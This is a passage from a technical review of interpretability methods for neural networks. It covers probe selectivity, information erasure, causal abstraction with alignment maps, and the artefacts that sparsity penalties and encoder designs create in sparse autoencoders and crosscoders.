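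Another problem is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this with ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Their probes predicted which of 45 parts of speech a word had. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

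$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table gives their results in percent. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
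| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe gains only 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task, but it memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Limiting it to 10 hidden units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A probe on the first layer predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately than one on the second, but this may be because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. A probe on an untrained network had an accuracy of 96.3%, almost the same as the second layer, but a selectivity of only 20.6.

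*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore just to memorise each word's tag, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

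Newer studies design the control around a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will let the model solve a task without writing out its reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

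*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a network can encode a property without using it. A probe trained only on the disconnected gender neuron would be highly selective, because a neuron with two possible values can't distinguish thousands of words.

### Erasing the information

If a network uses a property, removing it from the activations should harm the network's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used. Removing a direction $w$ of length one means replacing each activation vector $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. They then trained a new probe on the resulting activations and repeated the process until no linear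 probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common class.

A probe could identify the first word of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. Erasing detailed part-of-speech tags, by contrast, reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties they examined, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasure harmed BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample.

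The amount of damage depends heavily on the erasure method. Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to remove the detailed tags. Deleting the same number of random directions did less harm. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, they needed to delete 765 directions, and random deletion did more harm. They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the others. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property with a single calculation.

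| Erasure of detailed part-of-speech tags | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After equal random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, original study | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Repeated probes, new run | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech still holds, but the estimated damage falls from 82 points to between 23 and 29. *LEACE* (2023) had already warned that it is hard to attribute an effect to one concept after removing hundreds of dimensions. The gentler methods also erase only what a linear probe could detect, so nonlinear information about the property may remain.

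Interventions on newer models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The latents most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing the shared latents flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents aligned only with the probe and 1% for random latents. The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for relations such as category membership predicted and controlled the output fairly well in two Llama models, but often controlled it only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

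### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Erasure can show that a network needs some information, but not what it does with it. *Causal abstraction* tests a more specific claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the answer is "yes" if the two pairs match in being the same or different. A natural algorithm first computes whether the left pair is equal, then whether the right pair is equal, and finally compares the two results. To test whether a network computes the "left pair equal" variable, a researcher can proceed as follows:

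1. Choose a base input, such as (A, A, B, C), and a source input, such as (A, B, C, C). In the base, the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is "no".
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but take the value of "left pair equal" from the source. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer becomes "yes".
3. Run the network on both inputs. At one layer, replace the part of the base's activation vector that supposedly holds the variable with the same part of the source's vector, and let the network finish.
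4. Check whether the network also answers "yes".

The share of input pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

The hard part is step 3, because the variable need not occupy a neat set of neurons. An *alignment map* is a reversible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and then reverses the map. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation $R$, and the modified vector is

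$$h' = R^\top\big[(I - \Pi)\,R h_b + \Pi\, R h_s\big]$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source vectors, and $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the outputs after swapping match the algorithm's predictions. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the equality task, no set of individual neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation revealed them.

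The map is fitted to produce the predicted answers, so it raises the same concern as a powerful probe. Restricting the map to rotations limits what it can fit by using the linear representation hypothesis as a prior.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without the restriction. If any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

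- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the map powerful. Since each vector identifies its input, a map can store the identity of the whole input in every group of coordinates. Swapping one group then creates a mixture that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this mixture to any activation vector, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a map works like a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

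The theorem does not establish whether a researcher could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps. On the equality task, rotations matched the algorithm well in a small network's first layers and poorly in its third, which suggested that the variables were present only in the early layers. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. They also exceeded 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on networks with random weights.

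The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with nonlinear maps on randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family. These models cannot do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem's fifth assumption. The map must have supplied the solution, so the method fails this null test.

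Training reduced how complex the map had to be. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight nonlinear layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but one who allows any map can find any algorithm in any network. No one has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. They lean towards the linear reading of the indirect-object results because the accuracy of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own performance. But they can't justify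 this formally, and the linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem as a result about what it means to implement an algorithm. In their view, a map that gives full control over the network does show that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the map is, but a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

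An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their nonlinear map for the indirect-object task failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in training. Their maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set is too easy. Geiger and colleagues also stress that the contrived maps were hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and never got far above 50%, but not of the indirect-object task.

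### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to rotations does not remove the problem. Suppose a layer has two entries, $g$ for the subject's gender and $n$ for its grammatical number. The rest of the network ignores $g$ and produces a plural verb whenever $n$ is positive. All the test sentences have a singular subject. "The man" gives $(g, n) = (-2, -1)$ and "the woman" gives $(2, -1)$, so both lead to a singular verb.

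A researcher now tests the false claim that feminine subjects take plural verbs, using a swap along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = h_b + \big[(h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

When "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, the two vectors differ by (4, 0), and the swap adds (2, 2) to the base. The result is (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. In the other direction, the result is (0, −3), and the verb stays singular. Both outcomes match the false claim. The two vectors differ only in an entry that the network ignores, but swapping along the diagonal also changes the entry that the network reads. If the researcher swaps $g$ alone, the verb doesn't change.

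Makelov and colleagues (2024) called such results interpretability illusions. Their version combines two directions: one that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that affects the output but does not normally vary across those inputs. They argued that the intervention is unfaithful because it relies on the part of the activation space that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine feature can lie partly in that space. In the two-entry example, an earlier layer might write a feature along the diagonal, so that the vectors that normally occur are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping along the diagonal would then reproduce those vectors, even though later layers ignore one of the two entries.

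The reply shows that an intervention isn't necessarily invalid just because it changes a direction the network ignores. But the claim about gender is still false, because in that example the number entry is −1 for both men and women until the researcher intervenes.

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the network does use, but for separate purposes. For example, a model may need gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The paper proves that a reversible linear map can join two such directions if one separates the inputs cleanly enough and the other controls the output. A rotation can also join them under stricter conditions.

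The paper's experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1b, such a map made the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. In Llama 3.1 8B, another seemed to locate the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers, which a benchmark had proposed as a plausible variable. But deleting the two dimensions this map found lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13. Language models can sometimes compensate for lost components, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use this variable. The geometry is also evidence against both variables. In each case, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the output, while for genuine subject-verb agreement the two could be aligned.

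### Othello boards and circles of months

Whether a representation looks linear can depend on how the researcher labels the feature. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-style model on records of Othello games and found a nonlinear representation of the board. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues.

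The apparent nonlinearity came from labeling pieces by color instead of by whether they belong to the current player. Let $s$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The piece is black exactly when $s \cdot p = 1$. A linear rule based on $s$ and $p$ can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a nonlinear probe can compute the product and get all four right.

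Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Researchers often cite these cases against the strong version of the hypothesis because a circle needs two dimensions. But a set of one-dimensional features can also form a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a test where the features were known in advance. A small network learned to compress 10,000 features into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them. Each feature recorded only whether a particular common word appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text.

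In the text, January appears more often with December and February than with August. Suppose the covariance between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, are then waves around the year. If covariance fades with distance, the slowest waves typically carry the most variation, apart from a component that all months share. They give month $k$ the coordinates

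$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right)$$

Prieto and colleagues found the twelve months evenly spaced around a circle, both in the data and in the directions their network learned, although each month was a separate yes-or-no feature. The overlap between directions helped with reconstruction, since the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. When they gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

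Other circles come from a computation. In networks that learn clock arithmetic, no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other, but circles still form because the network calculates with sines and cosines. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that represent these values, and to 3% when they removed only those directions.

A picture of a circle doesn't show which kind it is. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This check can't settle the question for months in a real language model, because the model may inherit the circle from the text and also use it to calculate dates. Their experiment shows that correlations are enough to produce such a circle, but not that they produced the ones in GPT-2 and Mistral. The difference matters for sparse autoencoders, which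 can break a continuous curve into many separate latents.

### Making the hypothesis falsifiable

Counterexamples can refute the strong version of the hypothesis but not the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues consider this a serious problem, since many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it for their own case. Evidence that one feature is linear does not by itself show that another is. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for example, researchers found linear relations between countries and capitals, which often appear together in training text, but not between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often.

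Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim name one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. They also separate forming a representation from using it. A model has formed a linear representation of a feature $y$ if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{loss}(W h + b,\; y)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The expectation is over the chosen inputs, and the researcher sets the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the way expected from the feature's role.

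A failed experiment can now refute a claim, but a false claim may still pass. In the example with gender and number, a linear probe reads gender without error and the diagonal swap changes the verb as predicted, so the false claim meets both parts of the definition. To exclude it, the definition would also have to require that a claim correctly predict something about the network before any intervention, for instance that sentences about women already have a higher number entry than sentences about men.

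## What does a sparsity penalty do to the features it finds?

Sparse autoencoders look for linear directions, as probes and rotations do, but they also assume that only a few directions are active on each input. This assumption is reasonable because most concepts are absent from most inputs. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the word "Canada", which a language model might represent as a country, a noun, part of North America and a word that starts with C. These are only a few of the concepts the model can represent.

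The sparsity assumption works well when features are rare and independent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated data from four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. A sparse autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four directions. Problems arise when features depend on each other or when the researcher allows too few latents.

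### Shrinkage

Even a latent that has found the right direction gives a distorted reading under an L1 penalty. Suppose an input contains a feature with strength $a$, and the latent's value $z$ minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For positive $z$, the slope is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = 0$. The penalty therefore lowers every strength by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the strength is smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The largest strength was twice the middle one, but the latent's values for them differ by a factor of about 2.7.

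A penalty on the number of active latents behaves differently. Keeping the latent at $z = a$ costs $\lambda$, and switching it off costs $a^2$, so the latent keeps its full value whenever $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. Several newer designs work roughly like this:

- *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. It assumes that every input contains the same number of features.
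- *BatchTopK* keeps an average of $k$ latents per input across a batch. Inputs can differ, but the researcher still fixes the average. After training, one threshold applies to all latents.
- *JumpReLU* gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. It treats anything weaker as absent.

All three avoid L1 shrinkage, but they still reward descriptions with few active latents, which causes a more serious problem.

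### Absorption

Let the perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short". The child feature, "short", never occurs without its parent, "starts with S", so the activation vector is either $p$ or $p + c$. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct $p$ and $p + c$ exactly.

| Dictionary vectors | Latents on $p$ | Latents on $p + c$ | L0 on $p + c$ | L1 on $p + c$ |
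|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both measures of sparsity favour the merged dictionary, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on a word that starts with S. An ordinary encoder can produce this gap by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((p - c)\cdot h\big)$ for the parent latent, which gives 1 when $h = p$ and 0 when $h = p + c$. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

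Training can reach the merged dictionary gradually. If the child latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the L1 cost when both are present is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result in which the merged dictionary vector can grow longer, so the penalty falls to 1. Keeping the vectors at unit length makes the reduction smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

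Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is not strict. In one simulation, 5% of the child feature's occurrences were without the parent. When both were present, the parent latent stayed active, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a simulation with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty.

To look for absorption in a real network, Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes to read a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the same model. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent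 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

The network represents and uses the first letter of "short", so the exception came from the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues tested this by switching off the "short" latent, which made the model much less likely to name the right letter. Switching it off had no significant effect when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent's dictionary vector.

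They then counted such cases more systematically, classing a word as absorbed if the letter's usual latents were all inactive, the probe still detected the letter, and one other latent that pointed partly in the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets of L1 and TopK autoencoders. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

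This count is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction or the parent latent is only weakened. The count also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved the letter's information to a later position in the text. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, therefore measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, without the intervention.

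### Can a dictionary contain a hierarchy?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives absorption from the L1 objective without assuming how the data arose. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another is, unless their dictionary vectors point in the same direction. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't both have their own latents. The dictionary can make its latents mutually exclusive either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by keeping a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors.

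In *feature splitting*, a latent in a small dictionary is replaced by more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by latents for geometry and topology. The sparsity objective would produce this split whether or not the network has a general concept of mathematics, so the split is not evidence that the concept is missing. When two latents with different directions are active on an input, replacing them with a single latent along their sum always lowers the L1 penalty. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary therefore needs only one active latent per input, whatever the network represents.

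Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. No pair violated the condition on the kind of text used for training, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. For example, one latent responded to indentation in code and was always active when a second latent, for nested indentation, was active. Training had removed such hierarchies only on the kind of text it covered. The theory describes ideal dictionary learning without the restrictions of a particular encoder, so this agreement with a real autoencoder is useful evidence.

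### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too small has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call *hedging*. Suppose the parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those, but the autoencoder has only one latent. Its dictionary vector points along $p + sc$, where $s$ is the amount of the child mixed in. If the latent's value is the projection of the input onto this vector, the average squared error is

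$$\frac{0.20\,s^2 + 0.05\,(1 - s)^2}{1 + s^2}$$

The 0.20 is the probability that the parent occurs alone, and the 0.05 is the probability that both occur. The error is 0.05 for a pure parent latent, with $s = 0$, and falls to a minimum of about 0.038 at $s \approx 0.24$. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation with these probabilities, the child's share of the latent was also about a quarter of the parent's.

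The formula contains no sparsity penalty, so the reconstruction error alone causes the mixing. Raising the L1 penalty did not reduce the mixing in this simulation, because the latent is already active whenever the child is present. It did help when the child sometimes occurred alone and the correlation was weak, since a mixed latent would then be active on more inputs. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference.

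Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old dictionary vectors moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. Dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 latents or fewer showed much more of this movement than larger ones, but even those with 65,536 latents showed some.

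In a smaller experiment, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. The theory predicts this kind of related pair.

### The wrong number of active latents

Mixing can also occur when the autoencoder has enough latents but is allowed to use too few at once. Suppose both $p$ and $c$ are present and it can use only one latent. A latent that represents only one feature leaves out the other, while a latent halfway between them reconstructs their sum exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in this two-feature case, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes the features.

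They also simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered them. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained a mixture of features, yet this dictionary reconstructed the data better than the true features did under the same limit, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

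An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, although many latents remained correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. A researcher who is unsure of the right L0 is therefore better off starting too high and lowering it.

To choose L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the dictionary vectors overlap:

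$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs } i < j$$

Here $d_i$ is the dictionary vector of latent $i$. Latents that contain parts of the same features should point in more similar directions. In the simulation, the overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used only a few latents also performed best near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

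The probing results support this conclusion without relying on the overlap measure, which assumes that the network's own features are nearly perpendicular. The network that arranged the months in a circle breaks this assumption. It gave related features overlapping directions, so a dictionary that copied them correctly would score worse. For some layers, the overlap also barely changes over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, and suggest combining it with other tests. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, which would favour JumpReLU's separate thresholds.

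### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders counter absorption by training nested dictionaries. For example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On $p + c$, an active parent latent leaves a squared error of 1, and an inactive one leaves an error of 2. Keeping the parent inactive on "short" therefore increases the error in the smallest dictionary, even though it reduces the L1 penalty in the full one.

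But the inner dictionaries are very narrow, so they hedge. If the smallest contains only the parent latent, the earlier calculation applies and that latent takes in some of the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training. In a simulation with one parent and three children, the two effects nearly cancelled out at a weight of 0.25.

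For Gemma-2-2B, they set each level's weight to about three quarters of the next larger level's. This did better than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder on several benchmark measures, but not all. They also showed that no single weight can always balance every group of features. The table summarises each mechanism's trade-offs.

| Mechanism | Artefact it reduces | Assumption it adds | Problem that remains |
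|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | L1 shrinkage | Each input has the same number of active features | Absorption |
| BatchTopK | L1 shrinkage | The researcher knows the average number of active features | Absorption, and mixing if the average is wrong |
| JumpReLU | L1 shrinkage | Activity below a latent's threshold is not a feature | Absorption |
| Matryoshka | Absorption | General features fit into small dictionaries of chosen sizes | Hedging |

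### Shared features that look new

The choice of sparsity mechanism can also change what researchers conclude a model learned. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one value per input but two dictionary vectors, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to compare a base language model with the chat model made from it by further training (fine-tuning). If a latent's vector for the base model is close to zero, they may conclude that the chat model learned a new concept.

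*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways an L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its two vectors' lengths. Suppose a latent's value is 1, and the concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model but only 0.15 to the base model. With squared error and $\lambda = 0.4$, the earlier shrinkage formula gives a chat vector of length 0.8 and a base vector of length 0, so the concept appears to be absent from the base model when it is only weak there.

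The other problem also affects concepts that are equally strong in both models. A shared latent with value 1 and two vectors of length one has an L1 penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. Two separate latents, one for each model, reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, $1 + 1 = 2$. The L1 penalty therefore does not favour the shared latent, and a researcher who finds the separate ones would wrongly count a new concept. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the shared one.

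Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat model. For each latent, they calculated how well its chat vector explained the base model's activations, checking separately what the crosscoder had reconstructed and what it had missed. Most of the 3,176 failed these checks. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0, most of the apparently chat-specific latents passed.

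Minder and colleagues supported this result with an intervention. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the largest relative difference in vector length and split them into halves. For the first nine words or word pieces they measured, the half with the larger differences reduced the gap to the chat model's predictions by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the difference in length did not identify the more important half. Yet adding all the latents reduced the gap by about 78% with either crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder captured the chat model's behaviour just as well but attributed much of it to the wrong latents.

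BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of latents that both models share. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they found more apparently chat-specific latents, but the number that passed their checks did not increase. For the two versions of one model, the preference for shared latents seems to do more good than harm.

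The preference is harder to defend when the models differ more. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components on each input. Some latents were classed as shared because their dictionary vectors had similar lengths in the two models, even though those vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

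*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some latents for each model. In synthetic data with 102 concepts that belonged to only one of two models, this recovered more of those concepts than the usual design, but it generally also produced more false positives. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of the latents in advance, so they chose the number of supposedly exclusive latents themselves. They checked the latents by translating each direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map and steering both models with it. The reserved latents produced different behaviour in the two models more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder did.

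## Does the design of the dictionary decide which concepts appear?

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder as well as a sparsity penalty, and the encoder's form limits where in activation space each latent can be active. Hindupur and colleagues worked out these limits for several designs and tested what happens when concepts don't fit them.

### Where a latent can be active

In most designs, the encoder's nonlinearity takes the list of scores $v = Uh + b$, one per latent, and replaces it with the nearest point in a fixed set $S$:

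$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, $S$ contains only those with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Scores of (3, 1, −2) therefore become (3, 1, 0) under ReLU and (3, 0, 0) under TopK with $k = 1$. JumpReLU is a sum of two such projections.

A ReLU latent is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). JumpReLU's threshold only shifts the boundary, so both designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.

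TopK ranks the latents by score. If the latents have no individual offsets, doubling $h$ doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Each latent's region is then a union of pyramids whose tips meet at the origin, so TopK can separate concepts by direction but not by length.

To test the flat-boundary assumption, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. Each cluster stands for a concept. The near cluster centred at (1, 0) has far neighbours at (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6), and a third far cluster lies opposite at (−3, 0). Its centre is a weighted average of theirs:

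$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{4}{9}(1.5,\, 2.6) + \tfrac{4}{9}(1.5,\, -2.6) + \tfrac{1}{9}(-3,\, 0)$$

A latent's score at (1, 0) is the same weighted average of its scores at the three far clusters. If the score is positive at (1, 0), it must also be positive at at least one far cluster, so no ReLU latent can respond only to the near cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment that scored how well each latent matched a concept. The F1 score they used combines the share of the latent's activity that falls on the concept with the share of the concept that the latent covers, and a perfect match scores 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both, although the clusters all lie in different directions. A suitable geometry therefore doesn't guarantee that training finds the right latents.

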